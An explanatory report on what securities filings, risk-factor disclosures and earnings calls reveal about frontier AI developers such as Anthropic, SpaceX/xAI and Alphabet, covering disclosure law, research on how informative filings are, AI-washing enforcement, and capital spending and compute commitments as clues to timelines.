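# What securities filings and earnings calls reveal about frontier AI developers' priorities

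## Which AI developers report to investors, and what must they say?

Securities filings are documents in which a company that sells shares to the public sets out its finances, its plans and the risks it faces. In the United States, companies send them to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets and posts the filings in a free online database. Most listed companies also hold a quarterly earnings call, where executives present the latest results and take questions from analysts, who advise investors on which shares to buy.

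Securities filings and earnings calls are meant for shareholders, but they have also become a source of information about artificial intelligence. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, were until recently either divisions of very large listed firms or private start-ups that chose what to publish. In 2026 two of those start-ups entered the US public market: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and xAI, as part of the rocket company SpaceX. Both must now follow rules on what companies tell investors about money, plans and risk. How much outsiders can learn depends on what those rules require.

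### The documents

Before a company first sells shares to the public in an initial public offering (IPO), it must file a registration statement on Form S-1. Most of the form is a prospectus, which covers the business, the owners, the risks and the intended use of the money, and includes audited accounts. Most companies must give three years of income figures, but an "emerging growth company", with annual revenue under about $1.2 billion, may give two. The emerging-growth box is empty on the covers of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so both companies had to give three years.

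SEC staff read the drafts and send comments, and the company revises its text until they have no more. Staff look for missing or unclear disclosure but do not vouch for the text's accuracy. The covers of both prospectuses carry a required warning that the SEC has not ruled on the accuracy of the prospectus and that claiming otherwise is a criminal offence.

Once listed, a company reports on a fixed cycle.

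| Document | When it appears | Compulsory? | What an auditor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospectus (Form S-1) | Before the first public sale of shares | Yes | Audits the annual accounts |
| Annual report (Form 10-K) | Once a year | Yes | Audits the accounts and, at large established companies, the controls behind them |
| Quarterly report (Form 10-Q) | After each of the first three quarters | Yes | Reviews the figures, a lighter check than an audit |
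| Report of a major event (Form 8-K) | Usually within four business days | Yes, for events on the SEC's list | Usually nothing |
| Proxy statement | Before a shareholder meeting | Yes | Usually nothing |
| Earnings call | Usually each quarter | No | Nothing |

An auditor's opinion covers only the accounts and their notes. The auditor must also read the description of the business, the risk section and management's discussion of the results for anything that conflicts with the accounts, but the opinion doesn't cover those sections. The chief executive and finance chief certify each annual and quarterly report. A newly listed company can leave an assessment of its financial controls out of its first annual report. Anthropic and SpaceX also both ticked "non-accelerated filer" on the covers of their filings, a status that allows 90 days to produce an annual report, compared with 60 for the largest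 established companies.

Public companies must report certain major events on Form 8-K, generally within four business days. The SEC's list of these events includes major contracts, the departure of a chief executive and serious cyber attacks, but not dangerous results in safety tests. A developer that found such a result could report it voluntarily under "other events", and might have to disclose it somewhere if it mattered enough to the company's finances.

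The proxy statement lists what shareholders will vote on and discloses how much executives earn, including whether their pay is tied to revenue, share price or, conceivably, safety. It also carries shareholder proposals, which investors have used to ask Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft for reports on the risks of their AI products. Future proxy statements may contain less of both. In September 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed to rescind the rule that gives shareholder proposals a place in companies' proxy materials. In November it proposed, in *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), to concentrate pay disclosure on the chief executive and the finance chief. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) advises companies to prepare their 2027 proxy statements under the existing pay rules.

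The SEC has proposed letting companies report every half-year instead of every quarter. The CFA Institute and other professional bodies warned that this would widen information gaps between investors, as Almazora (2026) reported in *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) presents four accounting scholars' argument that the SEC has overstated the benefits and understated the harms. If the SEC adopts the change, an AI developer could publish accounts half as often, though analysts might still press it for quarterly numbers.

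Earnings calls are voluntary, and so is guidance, a company's public forecast of its own revenue, costs or spending. Companies usually publish their results in a press release just before the call and must then "furnish" the release to the SEC, which carries less legal liability than filing it. False statements by executives on the call can still lead to a fraud suit.

### Rules that shape the wording

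Companies' disclosure duties depend mostly on whether information is "material". In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the US Supreme Court defined a fact as material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote, and later cases applied the same test to buying and selling shares. In 1988 the court added that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on both its probability and the size of its effect. This matters for AI because companies often think the most serious risks are unlikely. The test is importance to investors, so harm that falls entirely on other people counts only to the extent that it affects the company through lawsuits, lost customers, new laws or a damaged reputation, or that shareholders would care about it for some other reason.

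Under the SEC's rule on risk factors, a company must describe the material factors that make an investment in it speculative or risky and explain the effect of each. The SEC discourages listing risks that could apply to any company, and requires any that are included to go at the end under a "general" heading. If the section passes 15 pages, the company must add a summary of no more than two pages. SpaceX's risk section runs from page 26 to page 64 of its prospectus. Sections can grow this long because a company that has named a risk is harder to sue when the risk comes true, so lawyers seldom advise leaving one out. But a company cannot safely describe something that has already happened as a possibility. In 2021, a federal appeals court allowed a suit against Alphabet to proceed over quarterly reports in which it disclosed no change in its risks after staff had found a privacy flaw in the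 Google+ social network.

In the section called management's discussion and analysis, a company must disclose known trends, commitments and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on its results or cash, including its large spending needs. For an AI developer, these can include plans for data centres and contracts for computing power. If a company omits a known trend from a prospectus, buyers of its shares can sue over that omission alone. But for annual and quarterly reports, the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) that private investors can sue for fraud over an omission only if it made something the company did say misleading. The SEC can still act on other omissions.

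Regulation FD, in force since 2000, bars a listed company from giving material information to analysts or favoured investors without also giving it to the public, at the same time if the disclosure is deliberate and promptly if it is accidental. This is one reason earnings calls are open to anyone and executives often answer sharp questions by repeating what the company has already published. The rule doesn't apply to private companies, which can show revenue forecasts or research plans to a few investors under a confidentiality agreement. The public learns of these only if someone leaks them.

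Companies also face limits on what they can say publicly around an offering. US law bans offers of shares before a registration statement is on file and, until the SEC declares it effective, restricts written offers to the prospectus and a few regulated supplements. Because an enthusiastic interview can count as an offer, lawyers impose a "quiet period". Google's founders broke theirs in 2004 with an interview in *Playboy*, and the company had to reproduce the interview in its prospectus. These limits are visible in Anthropic's (2026) announcement of its public filing on 26 October. The company gave its intended exchange and ticker symbol, said that it had not yet set the price or number of shares, told readers where to get a prospectus, and noted that no sale could take place before the registration took effect. After a listing, analysts at the banks that sold the shares customarily wait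 25 days before publishing, which for Anthropic means until mid-December 2026. *The SEC’s Proposal on Registered Offering Reform* (Juarez, Pinedo and colleagues) describes amendments proposed in May 2026 that would relax limits on communication for many companies and let more of them use Form S-3, a short registration form for raising further money quickly.

### Protection for forecasts, and its gap

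Congress created a "safe harbor" for forward-looking statements in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 so that companies could discuss the future without shareholders suing each time a forecast failed. These statements include projections of revenue or spending, plans for products, and the assumptions behind them. A listed company is not liable in a private suit if it labelled the statement as forward-looking and attached meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong, or if the investors cannot prove that the speaker actually knew it was false. This is why someone from investor relations starts every earnings call by reading a disclaimer and pointing listeners to the risk factors.

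The safe harbor applies to forecasts, such as a chief executive telling analysts that the company expects a certain kind of system within two years. It does not cover audited accounts or statements of fact, such as a claim that the current model passed its safety tests. It also does not stop the SEC from bringing its own cases, as the agency has over false claims about AI.

The 1995 safe harbor for forward-looking statements does not cover IPOs. The usual explanation for why Congress excluded them is that buyers are at their weakest in an IPO, because the company has no record of public reporting or past forecasts to check, while insiders know far more and have every reason to want a high price. Liability is also heavier, since buyers can recover from the company for a material falsehood in the prospectus without showing that anyone intended to deceive them. Companies therefore tend to keep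 numerical forecasts out of IPO prospectuses. SpaceX's prospectus still included a cautionary section on forward-looking statements. Such warnings can help because courts had developed a similar doctrine before 1995, under which specific warnings can keep a forecast from being misleading.

For Anthropic, the change comes in November 2026. The safe harbor did not cover predictions in its prospectus, but it will normally cover forecasts on its future earnings calls. A bolder forecast on a call next year may therefore reflect reduced legal exposure as much as a change in the company's expectations.

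### Who files as of December 2026

Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (the parent of Google) and Meta have reported to investors for years. SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026, filed its prospectus on 20 May and listed in June. SpaceX raised $75 billion according to CBS News, in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, or $85 billion according to Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*. The difference may come from the extra shares that the underwriting banks had an option to buy.

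Anthropic disclosed on 1 June that it was moving towards a listing, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Files Confidential SEC Paperwork for IPO* (2026). The public could not read its prospectus until 26 October, because the SEC lets companies submit drafts confidentially if they publish the filing at least 15 days before they start pitching the shares to investors. Anthropic priced its offering on 18 November, 23 days later, at $83 a share for 980 million shares (Anthropic, 2026), a total of $81.3 billion and a record for an IPO. About $2 billion went to existing shareholders who sold shares, and the rest, before fees, went to the company. The shares began trading the next day and closed just over $97, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

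OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is a major developer that has not yet filed publicly, so outsiders have no audited accounts or risk factors from it. In June it announced that it had submitted a confidential S-1, explaining, "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it" (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). It added that some of its plans would probably be easier to carry out while private. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026 (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). He cited safety, telling *Fortune* that "right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public". Ma notes, however, that the *New York Times* had reported in June that OpenAI was already leaning towards 2027, with SpaceX's offering a top consideration, so safety may not be the whole explanation.

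Two Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, went public before either American start-up. They began trading in Hong Kong on consecutive days in January 2026. Hong Kong requires accounts only twice a year, so their investors already get results on the half-yearly schedule that the SEC is considering.

| Developer | Status | Regular accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Listed March 1986 | Quarterly |
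| Amazon | Listed May 1997 | Quarterly |
| Alphabet | Listed August 2004, as Google | Quarterly |
| Meta | Listed May 2012, as Facebook | Quarterly |
| Zhipu | Listed in Hong Kong, 8 January 2026 | Half-yearly |
| MiniMax | Listed in Hong Kong, 9 January 2026 | Half-yearly |
| SpaceX, including xAI | Listed June 2026 | Quarterly |
| Anthropic | Listed 19 November 2026 | Quarterly |
| OpenAI | Private; confidential draft submitted June 2026 | None public |

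### One business among many, or the whole company

Companies with the same reporting duties can disclose different amounts about their AI work. Alphabet took in a little over $400 billion in 2025, nearly three-quarters of it from advertising. Accounting rules require a company to report results in segments that match how its top management runs the business. Alphabet's segments are Google Services, Google Cloud and Other Bets, a group of smaller ventures. Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models, is not a segment, and Gemini's earnings are spread through search, subscriptions and cloud contracts. Alphabet books the cost of developing its general AI models under "Alphabet-level activities", a remainder that also includes corporate overheads and certain legal fines. Readers can see that this remainder has grown, but not how much of the growth comes from AI.

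Materiality widens the gap, because a company judges importance relative to its own size. If Alphabet withdrew an AI product at a cost of $1 billion, the loss would equal about a quarter of one per cent of its 2025 revenue. Alphabet could argue that the loss was immaterial, though not on size alone, because SEC staff have told companies since 1999 that small sums can be material for other reasons. A company that sells little besides its models could hardly make that argument.

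Anthropic's whole business is building and selling AI, so its revenue, computing contracts, lawsuits and risk factors all relate to AI. The cover of its prospectus gives the company's legal purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit, and includes a long account of who holds the votes. Alphabet's investors have to look for AI inside an advertising company's accounts, and may find much less detail about it than Anthropic's investors do.

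SpaceX falls somewhere between the two. Its accounts combine xAI with rockets and the Starlink satellite network, so it can obscure the cost of a model much as Alphabet can. Yet the industry code on the cover of its prospectus is 7370, computer programming and data processing, the same code the SEC lists for Alphabet and Meta.

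## How far can filings and earnings calls be trusted as evidence?

A developer whose whole business is AI has to disclose more about it than an advertising company does, but investors still have to decide how much to believe. Lawyers draft a prospectus both for people who might buy the shares and for people who might later sue over them. The risk of a lawsuit makes the text more careful, but often no more informative.

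### Reasons for trust and reasons for doubt

The best reason to trust these documents is that false statements in them can be expensive. Investors who buy shares in an IPO can sue without proving intent, auditors check the accounts, and executives certify the company's later reports. A private company's blog post carries far less legal risk.

Filings also record contracts that a company must honour whatever its executives say in interviews. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), put Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion in hand. Anthropic can't pay for them unless its revenue grows enormously or investors keep supplying money, so the contracts are strong evidence that it expects one or the other.

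Risk sections deserve more suspicion, because lawyers want them to list every conceivable problem. Campbell, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings*, quote an annual report in which the gunmaker Remington warned that "weather and other Acts of God" might destroy stock in its warehouses. Such warnings are easy to add and can help in court. Huang, Shen and Zang (2018), in *The Unintended Benefit of the Risk Factor Mandate of 2005*, point out that a risk section may count as the cautionary language that gives a company's forecasts their legal protection. People tend to believe admissions that hurt the speaker, but that reason for belief is weaker in a prospectus, where admitting a danger can protect the company.

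The company is also trying to sell shares, and a higher share price brings in more money. The resulting bias can be towards understatement as well as hype. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic wanted to sound as much as possible like a normal company, and that it played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Another developer might exaggerate the danger, since calling a product dangerous also suggests it is powerful.

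Competitors can also read these filings, so a developer that told shareholders the cost or release date of its next model would be telling its rivals too. The facts most useful for judging how fast AI is moving are therefore among those a developer has most reason to withhold.

Economists have terms for sorting statements made under such mixed motives. One is the *costly signal*, an act that would not be worthwhile for someone who didn't mean it. Michael Spence set out the idea in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), where employers can infer something about a worker's ability from a degree because less able workers find it harder to earn one.

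The same logic applies to a contract for computing power. Suppose a developer tells investors that demand for its models will soar, and signs a contract for data centres to back up the claim. Call the benefit of being believed *B*. If demand does soar, the contract has a small net cost, *T*, because customers pay to use the machines. If it doesn't, the developer pays for idle machines, at a much larger cost, *F*. The contract is a credible signal when *T* < *B* < *F*, because signing is then worthwhile only for a developer that believes its own forecast.

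The inequality can fail. If executives expect shareholders or lenders to absorb the loss, *F* shrinks for them and they can afford to bluff. The contract is also evidence only about demand. A developer that orders more chips may believe its models will sell well without having any view on whether they are dangerous or when they will match human researchers.

*Cheap talk* is a statement that carries no direct penalty for the speaker, even if it is false. It can still be informative when speaker and listener want roughly the same thing. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that the message becomes less precise as the two parties' interests diverge. In their model, a speaker with a moderate bias can credibly convey a rough range but not an exact number. Legal liability turns some cheap talk into a costly signal, provided that a court could establish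 that the statement was false. A court could do so for "we ran these tests before release" but hardly for "we are committed to safety."

### What risk factors have told investors

Until 2005, companies had to list risk factors only when they offered securities for sale. That year the SEC extended the requirement to annual reports, which gave researchers thousands of risk sections to compare. Campbell and colleagues wrote a program that extracted the section from 9,076 annual reports for fiscal years 2005 to 2008. The sections averaged 4,902 words, about a tenth of the report. The researchers then counted words from a list of more than 300 risk terms, sorted into financial, tax, legal, economy-wide and company-specific groups.

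The text varied with the risks that companies faced, so lawyers were not simply pasting in the same warnings everywhere. Companies with more debt and more volatile shares wrote longer sections, and those with more debt devoted a larger proportion of the section to financial risk. Investors also seem to have learned something from the sections. The researchers isolated the part of each section that they could not predict from the previous year's text and the company's circumstances. Where this part was larger, the share price tended to dip when the report came out and to swing more widely over the following year.

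The effects are modest. By their estimates, doubling the number of risk words goes with a rise of about 0.016 in a share's beta (how strongly it moves with the market), compared with a sample average of 0.915. Much of the text is also there through inertia. Their prediction explained about 80% of the variation between sections, and companies very rarely delete a risk once they have listed it. The data are also old. Beatty, Cheng and Zhang note in *Are Risk Factor Disclosures Still Relevant?* that most academic evidence predates the 2008 financial crisis, which might explain why researchers have had a higher opinion of risk factors than regulators have.

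Length is a poor guide to quality, so Hope, Hu and Lu (2016) measured how specific the warnings were in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*. Their software counted names of people, places and organisations, percentages, sums of money, times and dates, then divided the total by the length of the section. In their example, "Our China business heavily relies on Microsoft for supply" scores higher than a statement that one segment relies heavily on one supplier. Accounting students scored a sample of sections by hand, and their scores agreed closely with the software's.

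Share prices moved further, up or down, in the three days around the filing when risk sections were more specific, and trading volume rose too. To check that the score wasn't just picking out a type of company, the researchers matched companies' 2006 risk sections with market reactions from 2001 to 2004, before annual reports had to include a risk section. They found no link, as expected if the disclosures themselves mattered. They also looked at Morgan Stanley's analysts, who must publish an optimistic and a pessimistic valuation alongside their main one. The gap between the two reliably predicted how far the share price would stray only for companies with more specific risk sections.

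They found that companies with more to lose from informing competitors wrote vaguer warnings, and that the market reacted to specific wording only at companies with little to lose this way. Frontier AI developers guard their training methods and release plans closely, so they presumably belong with the more secretive companies. Their risk sections are therefore likely to be vaguer than average on the matters rivals care about.

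Specific wording can also mislead. *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures* reports experiments in which people became more willing to invest when a company was specific about the causes of a risk, and less willing when it was specific about the consequences. A developer could therefore reassure investors by naming the laws and suppliers that might cause it trouble while saying little about how bad the trouble would be.

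Changes in the wording of a company's filings can help predict how it will perform. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) used the complete history of US companies' quarterly and annual reports to compare each report with the same company's earlier ones. Most companies copy last year's text and update the numbers. An investor who bought shares in the companies that barely changed their wording, and bet against those that changed it most, would have beaten the market by up to 1.88 percentage points a month, or more than 22% a year. Changes in wording also predicted lower profits, bad news and bankruptcy. Share prices did not react when the reports came out, which suggests that few investors had compared the two versions.

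The 22% is the best result among several versions of the strategy, so the typical gain was smaller. But a narrower test supports the basic finding. In *The Information Content of Risk Factor Disclosures in Quarterly Reports*, companies that updated their risk factors in a quarterly report had lower share returns around the filing date than companies that didn't. Investors may notice an explicit update more readily than a reworded paragraph elsewhere in the report.

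This method is harder to apply to newly listed developers because it needs an older filing. Readers can compare Alphabet's or Microsoft's risk factors across two decades, but Anthropic has only a prospectus and its amendments, and its first annual report will allow the first real comparison. If the SEC moves companies to half-yearly reporting, there will also be fewer versions to compare.

### What analysts get out of a call

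Matsumoto, Pronk and Roelofsen (2011), in *What Makes Conference Calls Useful?*, studied more than 10,000 earnings call transcripts to see whether investors learn more from the executives' presentation or from the analysts' questions. Both parts added information beyond the press release, but the question session added more, especially at companies that more analysts followed. When performance was poor, executives disclosed more in their presentations, and analysts' questions brought out still more.

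Comparing share-price movements in the two parts of a call has a weakness, because some trading during the questions may be a late reaction to the presentation. *The Role of Analyst Conference Calls in Capital Markets*, a doctoral thesis and related work by the same team, offers a check that doesn't depend on prices. It measures how long each part lasted in 10,062 calls from 2003 to 2005. When executives gave an unusually short presentation for their circumstances, the question session ran longer, especially at companies with many analysts. Longer calls also led analysts to revise their forecasts more and to forecast more accurately. The analysts were extracting information that executives had left out, deliberately or not.

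Analysts on earnings calls don't press equally hard on everything. One thesis found that they softened their tone when the news was bad, possibly to keep their access to management or to please clients who owned the shares. Companies can also choose whose questions to take, and those that call on friendlier analysts have tended to report more bad surprises and accounting corrections later.

Executives can also decline to answer. Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina (2019), in *Non-answers during conference calls*, searched 2,017,404 question-and-answer pairs from 2002 to 2015 for phrases such as "we do not disclose those numbers". About 11% of questions received a refusal, an "I don't know" or a promise to talk later. This share was similar over time and across industries.

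The search identified refusals only roughly. Paid workers and research assistants first classified 1,796 answers by hand. The researchers built their list of phrases from 1,296 of these and tested it on the other 500. The program classified 89% of the test answers correctly, but this overstates how well it detects refusals, because most answers contain none. The published rates imply that it flagged 95 of the 500 answers, of which 56 were real refusals and about four in ten were false alarms, and that it missed another 15 refusals. These errors matter little for comparisons across two million questions, but a person should read the transcript before judging a single answer.

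The refusals fit the worry about rivals. Executives were less willing to answer questions about products than other questions on the same call, and the difference grew with competition. To test whether competition was the cause, the researchers isolated the rise in competition from Chinese imports in the United States using the growth of Chinese exports to other rich countries, which American companies can't influence. They found that more competition led to less disclosure.

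Companies answered more questions overall in the year before they sold shares or debt, when they wanted investors' goodwill. But they became less willing to answer questions about future performance, since a forecast made just before an offering is more likely to lead to a lawsuit. Frontier developers face fierce competition and raise money repeatedly, so they are likely to be evasive about upcoming models and cautious about forecasts, even if they have nothing alarming to hide.

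Wöbbeking's *Analysis of earnings calls* examined 1.2 million answers and found that share prices fell shortly after executives dodged questions or gave muddled replies. An executive who knows this and still refuses to answer must think that answering would be worse. The refusal alone doesn't reveal whether the answer would have helped a competitor or frightened investors. Refusals also depend on how the question is asked. Gow and colleagues found in a later version of their paper that executives were more likely to refuse negative questions and requests for detail. A refusal is probably most useful as evidence when the company used to answer the question.

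### False claims about AI

Liability for false statements deters companies only if regulators enforce it. Regulators call false or inflated claims about AI "AI washing". The SEC brought the first cases, announcing settlements with two investment advisers in March 2024 (SEC, 2024). Delphia said it used its clients' data and machine learning to predict which companies were about to succeed, although it had no such capability. Global Predictions called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". They paid penalties of $225,000 and $175,000 respectively, without admitting or denying the findings. Delphia made its false statements between 2019 and 2023, in its SEC filings as well as on its website.

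An IPO prospectus can be unreliable too. According to *The First Real Test*, a survey of these cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the advertising-technology company Kubient told IPO investors that its AI software prevented about 300% more advertising fraud than competing products. The SEC alleged that the company had analysed no actual data. The former chief executive pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison.

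In the next large case, in April 2025, the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the private start-up Nate. He had raised more than $40 million by saying that the AI in Nate's shopping app completed purchases without human help, and he claimed a success rate of 93% to 97%. The government alleges that the true rate of automation was "effectively zero" and that contractors in a Philippine call centre placed the orders. Saniger pleaded not guilty. The law firm Quinn Emanuel calls it the first AI-disclosure case to head for trial, and argues that the earlier settlements left the limits of liability unclear.

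Other enforcers have joined in. Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, reports that scrutiny has intensified since the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, launched a group of cases against misleading AI claims in September 2024. Private investors are also suing more often, with seven AI-related class actions in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 16 in 2025. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings Surge in the First Half of 2026* (2026) counts 15 in those six months alone. Those suits made up 13% of the main category of filings but nearly three-quarters of investors' alleged losses, according to InvestmentNews' *AI lawsuits surge to dominate securities class action filings in 2026* (2026). Lawsuits are only accusations, and many follow a fall in the share price, but the size of the alleged losses suggests that some defendants are very large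 companies.

None of the companies in the government's cases trains frontier models, and each case depended on a fact that investigators could check, such as whether the software worked or who placed the orders. Investigators cannot check a prediction that AI will match human researchers by 2028 in the same way until that year. Enforcement may even make honest companies less informative. The law firm Quinn Emanuel advises particular care with concrete, verifiable metrics, and the easiest way for companies to follow that advice is to omit them.

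### Four questions to ask of a statement

The law, the economics and the studies suggest four questions to ask about any sentence in a filing or on a call.

1. Is someone liable if it is false?
2. Does it commit money?
3. Is it specific to this company?
4. Has it changed since the last filing?

The first two test whether the speaker believes the statement, and the other two test whether the reader learns anything new from it. A statement can pass one pair and fail the other. For example, Remington surely believed the warning about acts of God, but no investor learned anything from it.

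The table applies the questions to four statements. All but Anthropic's come from companies with long public records, because the test is easiest to judge when later events are known.

| Statement | Liable if false? | Commits money? | Specific? | Changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet's revenue for 2025 | Yes, including the auditor | Records money earned | Yes | Comparable every year |
| Anthropic's warning that it needs self-improving AI to keep up | Only if misleading when written | No | Yes | No earlier annual report |
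| Facebook's revenue forecast during its 2012 roadshow | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, downwards |
| Google's answer about overspending on AI, 2024 | Barely | Not by itself | Partly | Later spending figures test it |

Alphabet's audited revenue is about as reliable as corporate information gets, though it reveals little about AI. Unaudited figures need more caution. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but the prospectus filed in October, less than four weeks after the quarter ended, did not include that figure. Even accurate figures can be misread. Anthropic's accounts show a loss of about $80 billion, which Mowshowitz explains arose because the company's shares rose in value and it had to revalue notes held by investors. Its cash flow in the first half of 2026 was positive, at $3.9 billion.

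Anthropic's warning concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Mowshowitz reads the company as telling investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. The warning is specific, since very few companies could write it. But by itself it gives little reason for belief, because Anthropic would face no penalty if the need never arose. The $800 billion in computing contracts makes it slightly more credible by showing that the company expects to need vast computing power, though it might need that simply to serve customers. It will be worth comparing the wording in Anthropic's next annual report.

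Before an IPO is priced, executives pitch the shares to fund managers in a series of meetings called a roadshow. During Facebook's roadshow in May 2012, an executive phoned analysts at the banks running the sale and told them to expect quarterly revenue at the low end of the company's range. The banks passed the lower forecasts on to large investors by word of mouth. Small investors had only an amended prospectus, in which Facebook said that its user numbers were growing faster than the number of advertisements it showed. The private remark was more specific than the prospectus, and it was against Facebook's interest. Because few people hear such remarks, outsiders usually learn of them through leaks or lawsuits. A roadshow forecast about AI capabilities would deserve less confidence than Facebook's revenue warning, which investors could check within weeks.

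The last statement comes from Alphabet's call in July 2024, when an analyst asked about its spending on AI. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, said the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much. As an opinion about the future, this was close to cheap talk, and he made the bet sound less risky by adding that the company could use any surplus capacity elsewhere. But Alphabet's later accounts showed that its capital expenditure rose from about $32 billion in 2023 to more than $52 billion in 2024, so investors could see that Pichai had meant it.

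## What do spending plans and statements to investors reveal about timelines?

Alphabet's capital expenditure was a little more than $52 billion in all of 2024 and $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Companies seldom tell investors their timelines, meaning their forecasts of when AI will match people at most intellectual work, so outsiders look for clues in the spending. Spending shows roughly how much the companies expect to sell over the next five or six years, but it is a much weaker guide to when human-level AI will arrive.

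### Capital expenditure

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on assets that last for years. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta now spend most of theirs on data centres and the chips inside them. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) put their combined capex at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% above the same quarter of 2025.

| Company | Capex, third quarter of 2026 | 2026 guidance in January | 2026 guidance in October |
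|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | About $45 billion | Over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | Over $210 billion | Over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Microsoft's figure for the quarter is the total minus the other three figures. Amazon's figure includes warehouses and delivery as well as AI, and its cloud division, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion of it. Microsoft cut its July forecast of $175 billion by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, so the cut does not indicate weaker demand.

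Guidance for 2027 is qualitative. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects capex to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a trillion dollars between them. Their free cash flow, the cash left after capex, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year, and was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta in the third quarter. Analysts have begun to challenge executives about this on earnings calls.

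SpaceX, which owns xAI, is spending less but increasing its spending faster. Its prospectus put AI capex at $12.7 billion for 2025 and $7.7 billion for the first quarter of 2026, about 60% of the 2025 total.

Anthropic barely appears in this kind of comparison because its capex was only $482 million in the first half of 2026 (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). It rents most of its computing power, so its plans show up in its purchase commitments, which are contracts to pay for future goods and services.

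### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic had $265.6 billion of commitments at 30 June 2026. Journalists who read the October prospectus reported totals up to three times as large, and amended versions of the prospectus contained even higher totals.

| Total | What it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $265.6 billion | Commitments at 30 June 2026 | Anthropic |
| $475 billion | Future purchases of cloud computing | Kahn |
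| $630 billion | Seven contracts for cloud services and equipment leases | Tully |
| Up to $750 billion | Cloud purchases plus leases of chips | Kahn |
| $895.4 billion | Purchases and leases, including those signed after 30 September | Rijo |
| $900.9 billion | The same, as of the 10 November amendment | EconoTimes |

The figures differ mainly in their dates and in what they include. A balance-sheet total reflects a single date, and Anthropic kept signing contracts through the summer and autumn. The larger totals also add equipment leases to cloud service purchases. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives one total without chip leases and another with them. The total in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) includes more than the first of these and less than the second, and Mowshowitz's estimate of roughly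 $800 billion falls near the top of the range. The amendment of 2 November gave a single company-wide total, which had been blank a week earlier, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Eight days later Anthropic raised it to $900.9 billion, according to *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026).

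Tully found that Anthropic could not cancel about $441 billion of the seven contracts, or 70% of their total value. Anthropic has promised Google $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion. Sean (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic owes this money whether or not it uses the computers, but pays only as the suppliers deliver the capacity.

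The deal with SpaceX was much less binding when SpaceX disclosed it in May. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, nearly $45 billion in all, but either side could leave on 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). The firm obligation was therefore closer to three months' fees, or $3.75 billion. The deal seems to have grown since then. Kahn counted at least $389.9 billion promised to SpaceX and the three cloud companies together, which leaves well over $100 billion for SpaceX, possibly on stricter terms.

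The contracts also vary in length. inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude* describes Anthropic's promise to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years, and a supply from 2027 to 2031 of Google chips that Broadcom helps design. Across all its contracts, Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion in the 12 months after 30 September 2026 and expects to incur costs of $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest, about half the total, falls between 2031 and 2045.

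These dates make it possible to estimate how much Anthropic expects to sell. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion, which is about what it owes suppliers over the next 12 months. Between October 2027 and the end of 2030, the payments average about $117 billion a year. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was about twice what it spent on computing. To keep that ratio, it would need around $235 billion of revenue a year, three and a half times its current rate. Just to cover the computing bill, it would need to increase revenue by about 70%.

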